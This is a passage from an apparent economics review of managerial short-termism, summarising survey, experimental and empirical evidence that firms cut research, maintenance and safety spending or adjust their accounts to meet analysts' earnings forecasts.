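The survey's most quoted result, that 78 percent of finance chiefs would sacrifice long-term value, comes from a separate question about how much value the company would give up to avoid a "bumpy" earnings path, meaning profits that rise and fall from period to period. Of the respondents, 22 percent chose no sacrifice, 52 percent a small one, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. Two-thirds of the 78 percent would therefore give up only a small amount.

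Smoothing earnings differs from meeting a target, because a company can smooth its earnings by holding profit down in a good year, when it has no target to worry about. One interviewed executive's company made an unexpected $400 million gain from a sale. To make its profits look steadier, it paid for financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters, at $40 million a quarter.

The confusion began with a press release about the study from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. Its headline referred to meeting earnings expectations, although its opening sentence correctly referred to smoothly rising earnings. The working-paper version of the study, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), added a second mistake. According to its abstract, 55 percent of managers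 would avoid a very valuable project if it meant missing the consensus forecast, but the text gives 41 percent. The 55 percent matches the question about delaying a project for a small sacrifice. The abstract of the published article omits the claim.

According to Terry, almost half of finance chiefs would turn down a profitable project rather than miss the forecast. The nearest figure in the published table is again 41 percent, but that is the average probability of refusing the project (100 minus the 59 percent average probability of taking it), not a share of people. Only 34 percent of finance chiefs thought their company more likely to refuse the project than to take it, while 82 percent saw at least some chance of refusal. Some of the reluctance has nothing to do with missing the forecast, because the average chance of refusal was 20 percent even when the company would still have met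 it.

### The reasons executives gave

When finance chiefs were asked why their companies try to meet earnings targets, 86.3 percent agreed that it builds credibility with investors, 82.2 percent agreed that it supports the share price, and 77.4 percent cited the management team's reputation. Only 40.1 percent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses, and several interviewees explained that bonuses depend on internal targets, which are higher than the analysts' forecast. Executives may admit more easily to worrying about the share price than about their own pay. But they did talk about their careers, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

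The interviewees' explanation of why a small miss does so much harm closely resembles Stein's signal jamming. They believed that every company manages its earnings, that any healthy one can find an extra cent or two, and that investors know this. Investors therefore conclude that a company that misses by a cent has run out of ways to find it, and probably has worse problems. One finance chief compared a miss to seeing a single cockroach and assuming that there are hundreds behind the walls. A company that refused to manage its earnings would look the same to investors as one in trouble.

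Stein's model fits the responses from technology companies less well. It predicts less short-termism where current earnings are a poor guide to the future, which should be true of many technology companies. Yet 71.8 percent of their finance chiefs would delay a project, compared with 52.8 percent elsewhere. The sample included only about 40 technology companies, and some were probably mature businesses.

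The 46 privately owned companies have no listed share price to protect, but they were at least as willing as listed companies to cut spending. Of these private companies, 86.4 percent would reduce discretionary spending and 85.7 percent would give up value for smoother earnings. Graham and colleagues suggest that private companies want to reassure their lenders and build a record for a later stock-market listing. If so, the pressure comes from anyone who judges a company by its reported profit, and leaving the stock market would only partly relieve it.

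Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged a conflict between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions. Their examples were specific:

- A research-intensive company postponed worthwhile research when earnings were heading below the range it had announced, and put surplus earnings into research when they were heading above it.
- One company carried out "band aid" maintenance for several years, although refurbishing the whole plant at once would have been worth more.
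- Another would sell a patent to record income immediately, even if developing the invention itself would have earned more.

*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) describes a prominent company that had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them. The company went ahead with only two because its finance chief worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

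Some of the cuts in such stories may only be delays. The research-intensive company's rule moved research from lean periods to good ones, so the company may have spent about the same over several years. Its owners would still lose from the delays and from stopping and restarting work, but less than if the projects had been dropped.

Executives can also meet a target by lowering it. About 81 percent of respondents gave analysts some guidance about future earnings, and most of the interviewed finance chiefs steered analysts towards a number below their own internal target. This doesn't require cutting research or repairs. But publishing guidance makes a miss more embarrassing, and companies that gave a lot of it were less likely to take the 16 percent project when it meant missing the forecast (56 percent, against 64 percent at companies that gave little or none).

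### Real cuts instead of accounting changes

Finance chiefs were far more willing to admit to real earnings management, such as cancelling a project, than to accrual management. Only 7.9 percent agreed that their company might change accounting assumptions to reach a target, and 27.9 percent that it might draw on reserves it had set aside earlier. This pattern is bad for shareholders, who would lose less from a permitted accounting change than from a cancelled project.

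One interviewee explained that auditors can challenge a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge a business decision. The survey's timing probably mattered too, because it took place about two years after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and a year after Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced new penalties and required executives to certify their accounts. Executives may have been avoiding accounting changes, or only avoiding admitting to them. But the preference isn't purely a product of the Enron scandal, because William Bruns and Kenneth Merchant had reported in 1990 that managers considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting.

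Graham and colleagues suggest that value-destroying cuts may be even more extensive than the answers indicate, since people are reluctant to admit bad behavior. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the executives did not think they were behaving badly. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said that every company would or should take such steps if they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large. Many blamed the market for overreacting to misses. Campbell Harvey, one of the researchers, suggested in the press release that the executives might have been so open because they hoped to draw attention to the problem. If so, they also had a reason to exaggerate what market pressure made them do.

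### What analysts think of the cuts

Finance chiefs say they cut spending because of how outsiders would react to a miss. De Jong, Mertens and colleagues put similar questions to analysts at 11 of the world's largest investment banks in 2007 (*The Demand for Corporate Financial Reporting*, 2011). They received 306 usable replies, a 48 percent response rate, and interviewed another 21 analysts.

The analysts' answers suggest that the finance chiefs' fear is well founded. Among analysts, 79.7 percent agreed that a miss may point to previously unknown problems at the company, while 60.0 percent of finance chiefs thought outsiders might draw this conclusion. In interviews, however, the analysts said they examine management's explanation and change their valuation mainly if the long-term outlook has changed.

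The analysts thought poorly of most of the ways to avoid a miss.

| Step to avoid missing the target | Finance chiefs: company might do it | Analysts: it creates value | Analysts: it destroys value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending | 79.9% | 30.0% | 45.9% |
| Delay a new project at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 17.4% | 58.5% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next | 40.4% | 15.0% | 50.3% |
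| Offer customers incentives to buy this quarter | 39.1% | 17.8% | 56.8% |
| Draw on reserves | 27.9% | 9.4% | 53.1% |
| Buy back shares | 12.4% | 58.0% | 13.6% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 2.1% | 78.0% |

The finance chiefs were asked what their company might do, while the analysts were asked how those actions would affect its value. A finance chief could agree with the analysts that delaying a project destroys value and still expect to delay it, which would be short-termism.

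Analysts and finance chiefs differed most strikingly over share buybacks, which raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. Analysts liked them best, while finance chiefs were reluctant to use them. De Jong and colleagues suggest that visibility may explain this, since a buyback is easier to spot than a postponed project. That would support Stein's prediction that managers raise current earnings at the expense of later ones in ways outsiders cannot see. But analysts also had ordinary reasons to like buybacks, such as the return of spare cash to shareholders.

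Analysts share some of the responsibility for the pressure. About two-thirds thought the company they followed should give up at least a little value for smoother earnings, which are easier to forecast. They also complained that deliberate smoothing hides how a business is really doing. One analyst said, "We do not want them to smooth, but we love smooth earnings paths."

The working paper probably exaggerates how much analysts and finance chiefs disagree about smoothing earnings. It reports that 13.2 percent of analysts and 60.9 percent of finance chiefs favored a moderate or large sacrifice, a gap of about 48 percentage points. But the finance chiefs' figure in the original survey is 26 percent, which reduces the gap to about 13 points. The later journal article, *How does earnings management influence investor's perceptions of firm value?* (2014), describes the two groups' beliefs as generally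 consistent.

### An experiment with financial managers

Survey respondents describe their own companies, which differ in many ways, but an experiment can give everyone the same company and change one thing at a time. Sanjeev Bhojraj and Robert Libby, accounting researchers at Cornell University, had experienced financial managers choose between hypothetical projects, in some cases when the company was about to issue new stock. According to a summary by Graham and colleagues, managers facing a stock issue chose projects they believed would maximize short-term earnings and the share price, instead of the company's total cash flow.

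This is close to a direct test of one part of Stein's model, because a stock issue raises π, the manager's dependence on the current share price, without changing the projects. The experiment also avoids the difficulty with real research cuts, because the experimenters set each project's payoff and so know which is worth more.

Bhojraj and Libby also studied how reporting frequency can create a conflict between earnings and cash. Suppose project A earns $1 million in its first quarter and $9 million in its second, while project B earns $4 million in each, and the two are equal afterwards. A half-yearly report would show $10 million for A and $8 million for B, so a manager who wants good earnings would choose A, which also brings in more money. Under quarterly reporting, B would look better in the first quarter, and a manager about to sell stock might choose it.

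Frequent reports could also make managers less short-sighted. If a better project loses $2 million in its first quarter and earns $7 million in its second, while a rival project earns $3 million in each, a half-yearly report would show $5 million for the better project and $6 million for the rival. Quarterly reports would let investors see the better project improving. The effect of more frequent reporting therefore depends partly on when projects pay off.

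The managers' choices in the experiment may have benefited existing shareholders. A company that needs to raise $100 million must sell 5 million new shares at $20 but only 4 million at $25, so existing shareholders keep a larger part of the business at the higher price. That benefit could exceed what they lose from the weaker project, in which case the buyers of the new shares would bear the cost.

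The participants also had no job or money at risk in the hypothetical company, and no board or colleagues to argue with. A real executive might cut more, because missing an earnings target threatens their career, or less, because engineers and division heads would object. The experiment is good evidence that dependence on the share price can change which project a manager picks, but it cannot show how often this happens in real companies.

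## Research spending at firms that just meet their targets

Unlike experiments, company accounts do not show what a cancelled project was worth, so researchers who use them have to look for indirect signs of short-termism. They check whether research spending is unusually low at companies that needed only a little more profit to meet a target.

### Bunching above the forecast

Figures in Terry's *Supplement to “The Macro Impact of Short-Termism”* (2023) compare the annual profits of about 2,500 US companies from 2003 to 2018 with consensus forecasts made about a year before the results. They show unequal numbers of companies landing slightly below and slightly above their forecasts. If nobody tried to meet forecasts, the two numbers should be about equal.

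| Distance from the forecast | Share of results below it | Share of results at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| 5% to 10% | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| 10% to 25% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| 25% to 50% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| More than 50% | 13.3% | 8.2% |

Results that miss the forecast by 5 to 10 percent make up 5.8 percent of the total, and those that miss by less than 5 percent make up 8.5 percent. The share rises to 15.7 percent for results that meet the forecast or beat it by less than 5 percent, then falls to 9.9 percent for those that beat it by 5 to 10 percent. The largest change is at the forecast itself. Economists call this concentration of results just above a threshold "bunching."

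Bunching may once have been stronger. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, companies met or just beat forecasts less often, and the share-price premium for doing so disappeared. But every result in the table dates from after those scandals, so bunching continued.

Bunching alone doesn't show how companies meet their targets. They may cut research, adjust their accounts or persuade analysts to lower the forecast. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, also cites an argument by Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton that part of the bunching comes from how researchers select companies and scale their profits. Terry's year-old forecasts reduce the problem of persuasion, because executives can't lower them by talking to analysts later in the year. But investors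 compare results with newer forecasts, so a company that narrowly met the old forecast may have missed the newer one.

Researchers test whether firms cut research spending to meet their targets by comparing firms that just met the forecast with firms that just missed it. The two groups report almost the same profit relative to the forecast, so a sharp difference in their research spending suggests that some firms cut research to meet it.

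### Early studies of research cuts

Most early researchers used simpler targets than the analysts' forecast, such as avoiding a loss or a fall in profit. Baber, Fairfield and Haggard studied loss-making companies in 1991 and, according to *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005), found that companies cut research spending when concerned about reported income. In 2006 Sugata Roychowdhury also looked for other kinds of real earnings management, including cuts in selling and administrative costs and price discounts that bring in sales sooner.

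Such cuts appear modest. *Stock options, R&D, and the R&D tax credit* reports that companies reduce research spending by 0.46 percent of total assets to avoid a fall in earnings. Research spending averaged 5.8 percent of assets among the companies that Cheng and colleagues studied, so a cut of that size would be about 8 percent of a typical research budget.

Perry and Grinaker (1994), in *Earnings expectations and discretionary research and development spending*, used analysts' forecasts and found that unexpected research spending rose roughly linearly with unexpected earnings. This is weak evidence that companies cut research to meet targets, because they may simply spend more on research in good years, and a linear relationship has no jump at the forecast.

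Shareholders may affect whether managers cut research to raise earnings. Bushee's *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998) examined companies that could reverse a fall in earnings by making such cuts. Managers were less likely to cut research when institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, owned a large part of the company. But they were significantly more likely to do so when ownership was extremely high among institutions that traded often and bought shares whose prices had been rising.

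In a later article, *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors*, Bushee calls the frequent traders "transient" institutions and contrasts them with "dedicated" ones, which hold large stakes for a long time. The difference fits Stein's model if managers with transient shareholders worry more about the current share price.

Wahal and McConnell (2000), in *Do institutional investors exacerbate managerial myopia?*, studied more than 2,500 US companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that those with more institutional owners spent more on research and plant, relative to their industries. They found no support for blaming institutions in general for short-termism. This agrees with Bushee's main result and doesn't contradict the exception, which concerns only one type of institution.

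However, frequent traders may be buying shares in companies they already expect to cut costs, rather than causing the cuts. *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* reduces this problem by studying companies around the time they joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. Those that gained many frequent traders as shareholders cut long-term investment and reported higher short-term earnings, compared with those that gained few. Their share prices got a boost that later reversed. Investors still chose which of the new members to buy, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

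### Companies that publish regular forecasts

Executives who publish quarterly earnings forecasts set themselves a public target. Cheng and colleagues compared 309 companies that issued forecasts in an average of 9.7 of the 12 quarters from 2001 to 2003 with 340 that issued them in an average of 1.1. The frequent forecasters spent 4.8 percent of their assets on research each year, and the occasional forecasters spent 6.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for industry, size, growth prospects and other differences, the gap shrank to 0.68 percentage points, still more than a tenth of the occasional forecasters' spending.

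The gap was largest in healthcare, where frequent forecasters spent 9 percent of assets on research and occasional ones spent 24 percent. Some of the occasional forecasters may have been young drug developers with large laboratories and no profit to forecast, so the two groups could be quite different businesses. Cheng and colleagues point out that executives who already focus on the short term may choose both to publish forecasts and to cut research, and they do not claim that the forecasts cause the cuts.

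Frequent forecasters met or beat analysts' final consensus forecast in 86 percent of quarters, compared with 75 percent for other companies. They met or beat the consensus from the start of the quarter slightly less often than the others, 50 percent of the time against 53 percent. When a company's profit fell short of that opening consensus, frequent forecasters still met the final one 75 percent of the time, and the others only 52 percent. Their advantage therefore came from analysts lowering their forecasts during the quarter, which does not require a company to cut research. Cheng and Subramanyam (2010), in a later version of the paper, conclude that frequent forecasters both persuaded analysts to lower their forecasts and cut research.

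By contrast, *Is Earnings Guidance Associated with Less Firm Innovation?* (Chen, Huang and Lao, 2015) matches companies that publish forecasts with similar ones that don't, and finds that the forecasters later had more patents and patent citations. Because the evidence conflicts, publishing forecasts is not a reliable sign of short-termism.

### Terry's threshold comparison

Terry made the most detailed comparison of just-meeting firms with narrow misses, using about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. The companies were mostly large and accounted for about half of all US research spending in 2018. For each company and year, Terry subtracted the profit forecast made at the start of the year from the actual profit, then divided the difference by the company's assets. He also subtracted each company's average spending growth and the average for each year, so that fast-growing companies and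 boom years would not distort the results.

Terry then fit one straight line to the companies below the forecast and another to those above it, giving the most weight to those nearest the forecast. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at the forecast. Lower research spending raises profit, so companies that spend less will naturally beat forecasts by more. That effect should produce a gradual slope, so it would not explain the sudden jump Terry measured.

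| Outcome | Just-meeting firms compared with narrow misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower | 1.6 |
| Growth in overhead | 3.5 points lower | 1.0 |
| Growth in plant and equipment investment | 2.0 points lower | 1.5 |
| Growth in patents granted, over four years | 23.0 points lower | 7.2 |
| Executives' total pay | 3.6% higher | 1.7 |
| Executives leaving in the following year | 2.8 points lower | 0.8 |

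The gaps in research and overhead spending were more than twice their standard errors, which rarely happens by chance alone. The gap in plant and equipment spending fell short of that threshold, and it was only about a quarter as large as the research gap relative to how much each kind of spending normally varies. The accounting rules would lead one to expect this, since cutting an equipment order does little for this year's profit.

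The research gap is small in dollars. The median company spent $56 million a year on research, so a 4.4 percent gap is about $2.5 million. Median overhead, which includes advertising and administration, was $358 million, so a 3.5-point gap is about $12.5 million. The two amounts partly overlap because Compustat, the database of company accounts that Terry used, often includes research in overhead. Even so, most of the money seems to come from outside research, and studies of research budgets alone will miss it.

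A company can cut research spending quickly without dismissing scientists. In US government surveys for 2008, materials, specialized equipment and facilities made up about 40 percent of companies' internal research budgets. Terry notes that relabeling research as another expense would seldom help a company meet a profit target, because it would usually still have to subtract the cost from current profit. Shen (2013) nevertheless warns against drawing conclusions from reported research expense alone.

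Patents provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's accounts. The 23-point gap is the largest of four that Terry calculated:

| Years after the profit report | Gap in patent growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 points | 3.7 |
| 2 | 10.8 points | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 points | 6.2 |
| 4 | 23.0 points | 7.2 |

All four estimates point to fewer patents at just-meeting firms, but they vary too much to support a precise figure. The 4.4-point gap in research spending also looks too small to explain the 23-point gap in patents. By Terry's estimate of how innovation responds to research, 4.4 percent less spending would reduce innovation by roughly 2 percent. Patent offices also usually take more than a year to decide on an application, so many of the patents missing in the first year would have come from research done before the cut. Some of the patent gap probably reflects differences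 that already existed between the firms.

### Why the gaps are not the effect of meeting a target

Researchers often use this kind of comparison to measure causal effects. If a university gives scholarships to everyone who scores 80 or more on an exam, students with 79 and 80 are nearly identical, and luck decides who gets the money. Later differences between them are a good measure of the scholarship's effect. The comparison fails if some students can add a point to their own score, because those who do may differ from those who don't.

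Managers can add a cent to their own earnings, so Terry treats the gaps only as a sign that companies are manipulating their results.

The gap in average research growth between companies just above and just below the forecast can be much smaller than the actual cuts. Suppose 100 companies are heading for profits just above the forecast and 50 for profits just below it, and all of them plan to increase research spending by 5 percent. Thirty of the 50 reduce their research growth by 12 points, to −7 percent, and end up just above the forecast. The 130 companies now above it have average research growth of 2.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the 20 still below. The gap is 2.8 points, although each of the 30 companies reduced its research growth by 12 points.

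Now suppose the 30 companies are unusually strong and had planned to increase research spending by 15 percent. After the same 12-point cut, their spending still grows by 3 percent. Average growth above the line is then 4.5 percent, and the gap almost disappears despite the cuts.

Terry expects strong companies to cluster just above their profit targets because their larger research budgets let them make up a shortfall with a proportionally smaller cut. Their sales and profits also tend to stay high afterwards. Good later results at firms that just meet their targets are therefore not evidence that the cuts were harmless, since these firms might have done even better without them.

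Selection can also make the problem look worse than it is. A company with several failing research projects can meet its earnings target with little loss by ending them, which might be the right decision anyway.

The comparison also leaves out companies that cut research and missed the forecast anyway. If managers cannot predict their final profit well, they may trim research all year as a precaution, which lowers budgets at companies on both sides of the forecast. In Terry's model, when managers can predict profit less well, the gap between the two sides is smaller but the total loss of research is larger. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that earnings pressure does little harm.

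### Why managers cut spending that investors can see

These results are hard to reconcile with Stein's model, which assumes that investors cannot see managers cutting investment, because investors can see research spending fall. Bebchuk and Stole's model predicts that managers will spend too much on research when investors can see the spending. Tong and Zhang find in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* that markets penalize companies for cutting research to meet earnings goals.

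One likely explanation is that investors see the cut but not the reason for it. In Terry's data, a company's research growth typically varies by about 25 points from year to year, even after removing company and year averages, so a drop of four or 12 points would hardly stand out. Companies also report only their total research spending, which falls by the same amount whether a project has finished, failed or been put off until January.

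Managers may also not need to hide the cut. Analysts in Terry's model know that managers are under pressure, so their forecasts already allow for the usual amount of cutting. But managers can largely foresee temporary good or bad luck in this year's profit, and analysts cannot. A manager who expects to fall slightly short can cut research spending to make up the difference and avoid the penalty for a miss. This works even if everyone notices the cut later, as long as the manager's pay or job depends on meeting the target.

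Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026) suggest in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* that cutting research can itself impress investors. In their model, a company's value has fallen and only its managers know whether the damage will last. Managers who know it is temporary underinvest to raise earnings, which signals financial strength. The strongest companies don't need to send this signal, so some of the companies that cut research would be sound but not outstanding.

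### Raising prices on existing customers

Stein's clearest example of hidden short-termism was a company that charges too much today and loses customers later. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, looked for this with Terry's method, using data on about 2,200 US companies from 1990 to 2019. They estimated each company's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. Markups grew 1.36 percentage points more at firms that just met their targets than at firms that just missed them, with a standard error of 0.63. For comparison, markups rose or fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year.

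They also counted positive and negative sentences about customers in transcripts of earnings calls. Two years later, the tone had worsened by almost 10 percent more at the firms that just met their targets. This fits the idea that these firms had damaged their customer base, but it is weaker evidence than a record of customers leaving, because it measures what executives said. Only 1,770 company-years had the necessary data.

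The markup result also has a weakness. Companies do not publish the cost of producing an extra unit, so the researchers had to estimate markups from company accounts. A company that records sales early or understates its costs will appear to have raised its markup even if its prices have not changed. Errico and colleagues acknowledge this. They also cannot tell whether companies raised list prices, offered fewer discounts or sold more of their most profitable products.

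A company can raise this year's profit by cutting prices to attract sales that would otherwise come next year, as Roychowdhury describes, or by raising prices for customers who are slow to leave. Both can be short-termist, so a change in average prices is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to later sales.

### Evidence that companies mainly adjust their accounts

Shore used mergers between brokerage firms to avoid comparing companies that met the forecast with companies that missed it. When two brokerage firms merge, they often both employ an analyst who covers the same company, and one of the two analysts loses their job. If the departing analyst was an optimist, the consensus forecast falls even though nothing about the company has changed. Shore found 27 such mergers between 1990 and 2020, after which 232 analysts stopped publishing forecasts. The analysts who left had been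 about as optimistic and as accurate as those who stayed, so their departures changed companies' earnings targets almost at random.

Companies' reported earnings moved almost one for one with the consensus forecast, rising when the change in analysts raised it and falling when the change lowered it. The fall is surprising if executives care only about avoiding a miss, because a company with a lower target could beat it by more. It fits better with continuous pressure, as in Stein's model, than with a penalty that applies only for missing the target. Shore therefore builds on Stein's model and leaves out such a penalty.

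To see how companies changed their profits, Shore split earnings into cash flow and accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow. Cutting research saves cash, so large cuts should raise cash flow. In this analysis, a one-unit increase in the forecast raised earnings by 1.26 units. Accruals rose by 1.42 and cash flow fell by 0.06, which suggests that companies changed their accounts rather than their operations.

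The cash flow estimate is very imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.70, so the data are compatible with a rise in cash flow of as much as 1.3 units, which would account for the whole increase in earnings. Shore also looked directly at research and other real spending, and some of the results pointed to cuts while others didn't. He concludes that accruals are the main channel but that the evidence doesn't rule out real earnings management.

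Irani and Oesch (2014), in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, also used brokerage mergers but found that companies did less real earnings management and more accrual management after losing an analyst. Analysts' scrutiny may make accrual management riskier, leading managers who still want to meet the forecast to cut real spending instead.

The two results can both be true, because Shore measured how companies respond to a higher or lower forecast, while Irani and Oesch measured what happens when fewer analysts follow them. Timing may also matter, because managers can still adjust accounting estimates after the year ends, when it is too late to cut that year's research spending. A forecast that changes late in the year might mainly affect accruals, while a target that managers have known about for months could also affect the research budget. Shore's results make it unlikely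 that companies usually cut research to reach a forecast they would otherwise miss, but they do not rule out the modest cuts that Terry found at firms near their targets.

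## Maintenance, worker safety and pollution

A company's published accounts rarely show that it has put off a repair. US companies report research spending separately, but they can include the cost of repairs, safety training and pollution control in overhead or the cost of making their products. Stein predicted that companies would cut this kind of hidden spending most. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, four in five finance chiefs said their company might cut discretionary spending, which included maintenance. But researchers have mostly had to infer whether companies actually make these cuts from injuries and emissions.

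### A disclosure that ended in 1994

US companies once had to report their repair and maintenance costs in a schedule attached to the annual report. The SEC ended the requirement on December 13, 1994, to save companies the expense of preparing it. Companies and accounting firms generally supported the change, while financial analysts generally opposed it. Behn, Riley and colleagues (2008), in *Discontinued SEC Required Disclosures*, found that only 14 of the 352 sampled companies still published these costs a year later. They also found that the figures had helped explain changes in companies' market value, so investors had probably been using them.

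Maintenance budgets can be large enough that deferring a little work lets a company meet its earnings forecast. Bhat (2000), in *The determinants of maintenance expenditures in chemical companies*, notes that several manufacturers spend more on maintenance than they earn in net profit, and that they can easily cut that spending in any one year by deferring work. Suppose a company's maintenance bill equals its net profit, and it is on course to earn 49 cents a share against a forecast of 50. At a 21 percent tax rate, it could make up the missing cent by deferring about 2.6 percent of the quarter's maintenance.

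The direct evidence that companies do this comes mainly from one 1995 study. In *The Relationship Between Earnings Goals And Expenditures For Repairs And Maintenance*, Perry and Grinaker used the old disclosures to test whether maintenance spending responds to earnings goals. According to Behn and colleagues, Perry and Grinaker collected the figures by hand for 196 companies from 1975 to 1990. Companies spent less on maintenance when profit was lower than expected and more when it was higher. The study measured profit before subtracting maintenance, so a cut in maintenance could not itself produce the profit surprise.

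Perry and Grinaker's results support short-termism less strongly than they first appear to. A factory that runs extra shifts earns more and wears out its machines faster, so profit and maintenance would rise and fall together even if managers ignored their targets. Perry and Grinaker also based expected profit on the company's own past profit, not on analysts' forecasts. Their results show that maintenance spending is flexible, but not that companies cut it to meet a forecast. Companies no longer make the disclosures the test used, so nobody can repeat it on more recent accounts.

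Hiding maintenance costs may also have made it more tempting to cut them. Behn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hunton, Libby and Mazza asked 62 finance chiefs and chief executives to choose which securities a company should sell. The executives managed earnings less when the accounts would make a sale's effect easy to see. Selling securities is very different from skipping repairs, but the result fits Stein's prediction about visibility.

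### Injuries at just-meeting firms

Injuries are easier to study than safety spending because employers have to record them. From 1996 to 2011 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected injury figures from about 80,000 workplaces a year. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched such records to the companies that owned the workplaces. They found significantly higher injury and illness rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them.

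Injury rates are roughly 12 percent higher at firms that meet analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share than at other firms, according to the researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5 to 15 percent after adjustment for other differences. The data cover more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Before adjustment, the median workplace at these firms had 4.24 recorded injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere.

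As with Terry's research figures, the effect at some companies could be much larger than these averages. If only a third of the firms that narrowly met their earnings targets had neglected safety, injury rates at that third would have to be about 36 percent higher to produce an average difference of 12 percent.

Caskey and Ozel found signs that heavier workloads and lower spending both contributed to injuries at firms that just met earnings expectations. At these firms, a 10 percent rise in output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries, relative to other companies. Longer hours leave less time to rest, and hurried workers may skip precautions. Injuries at these firms were also higher where discretionary spending per employee was unusually low. But that spending covers much more than safety, so the researchers could not confirm that companies had cut training or supervision.

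Safety spending can be a large part of overhead in a dangerous industry. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) cites an estimate by the drilling company Patterson-UTI that its safety spending from 2001 to 2010 equaled 32 percent of its selling, general and administrative costs. A general cut in overhead at such a company could easily reduce safety spending.

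The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where injuries had more immediate consequences for the company. Caskey and Ozel found this in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raise the cost of workers' compensation insurance more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. According to UCLA Anderson Review, injury rates at companies that just met forecasts were more than 6 percent lower where unions had a large presence. One would expect this pattern if managers neglect safety because the consequences usually arrive late and are hard to see. But unions may also be more common at large, well-established plants that are safer for other reasons.

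The timing of the injuries is less certain. OSHA's figures are yearly totals, so they cannot show whether injuries rose in the last weeks before a company closed its books or resulted from overworking staff all year.

Firms may also put pressure on workers in other ways. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Aneesh Raghunandan found that firms that just met earnings expectations were nearly 14 percent more likely to commit wage theft, such as denying overtime pay. It also describes work by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, who found that workplaces that head-office managers could easily reach normally had fewer violations, but the relationship reversed when those managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Visits from headquarters can apparently pass on earnings pressure as well as reduce violations.

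Whether neglecting safety is short-termist depends on how much the injuries later cost the company. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013), in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, cite estimates that workers require $20,000 to $70,000 in extra pay, in 2000 dollars, for each non-fatal injury they expect. At a company with 10,000 workers, a 12 percent increase from 3.69 injuries per 100 workers would mean about 44 more injuries a year. If workers recognized the higher risk, the company would eventually pay about $0.9 million to $3.1 million more in wages for each year the risk stayed higher. That range includes the $1.27 million of spending that the company with 100 million shares had to cut to raise earnings per share by a cent. The company's owners might therefore gain or lose from the cut, even before counting insurance, lawsuits and lost production, but the injured workers would be worse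 off in both cases.

### Shortage of cash as a rival explanation

A company may neglect safety simply because it has run out of money. Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries from 2002 to 2009 and found that workplaces had more injuries in years that their parent company began with more debt relative to its assets. They argue that safety spending is easy to cut. Contracts entitle lenders, suppliers and employees to payment, but few specify how often a company must hold safety meetings or replace old machines. The benefits of safety spending are also hard to demonstrate to whoever sets the budget.

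Poorly run companies might accumulate both debts and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits that US companies brought home from abroad. Injuries then fell at companies that had such profits waiting overseas, compared with other companies.
- Some companies own oil operations alongside unrelated businesses. When changes in the oil price brought these companies more cash, injuries fell at their non-oil workplaces, and when they brought less, injuries rose.
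- Some companies had large debts due for repayment just after the financial crisis began, when it was hard to borrow again. Injuries rose at these companies compared with others.

The third comparison best separates cash needs from earnings, because when an old loan falls due affects how much cash a company needs but has little direct effect on that year's profit or on analysts' forecasts. A company can therefore cut safety spending for reasons unrelated to its earnings target. An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but it used a small sample and counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries.

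Lack of cash does not easily explain Caskey and Ozel's result, however. Many companies that miss their forecasts by a wide margin are probably short of cash, so injuries should be most common there, but they were more common at companies that had just met the forecast. A company short of cash would also have reason to cut different things from one trying to meet a profit forecast, because buying equipment uses cash immediately but reduces profit only gradually.

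| | Company short of cash | Company just short of its earnings target |
|---|---|---|
| Where injuries should rise most | At companies with heavy debts or a sudden loss of cash, whatever the forecast | At companies within a cent or two of the forecast |
| New safety equipment | Managers delay it, which saves the full price at once | Managers gain little by delaying it |
| Training and routine repairs | Managers cut them | Managers cut them |

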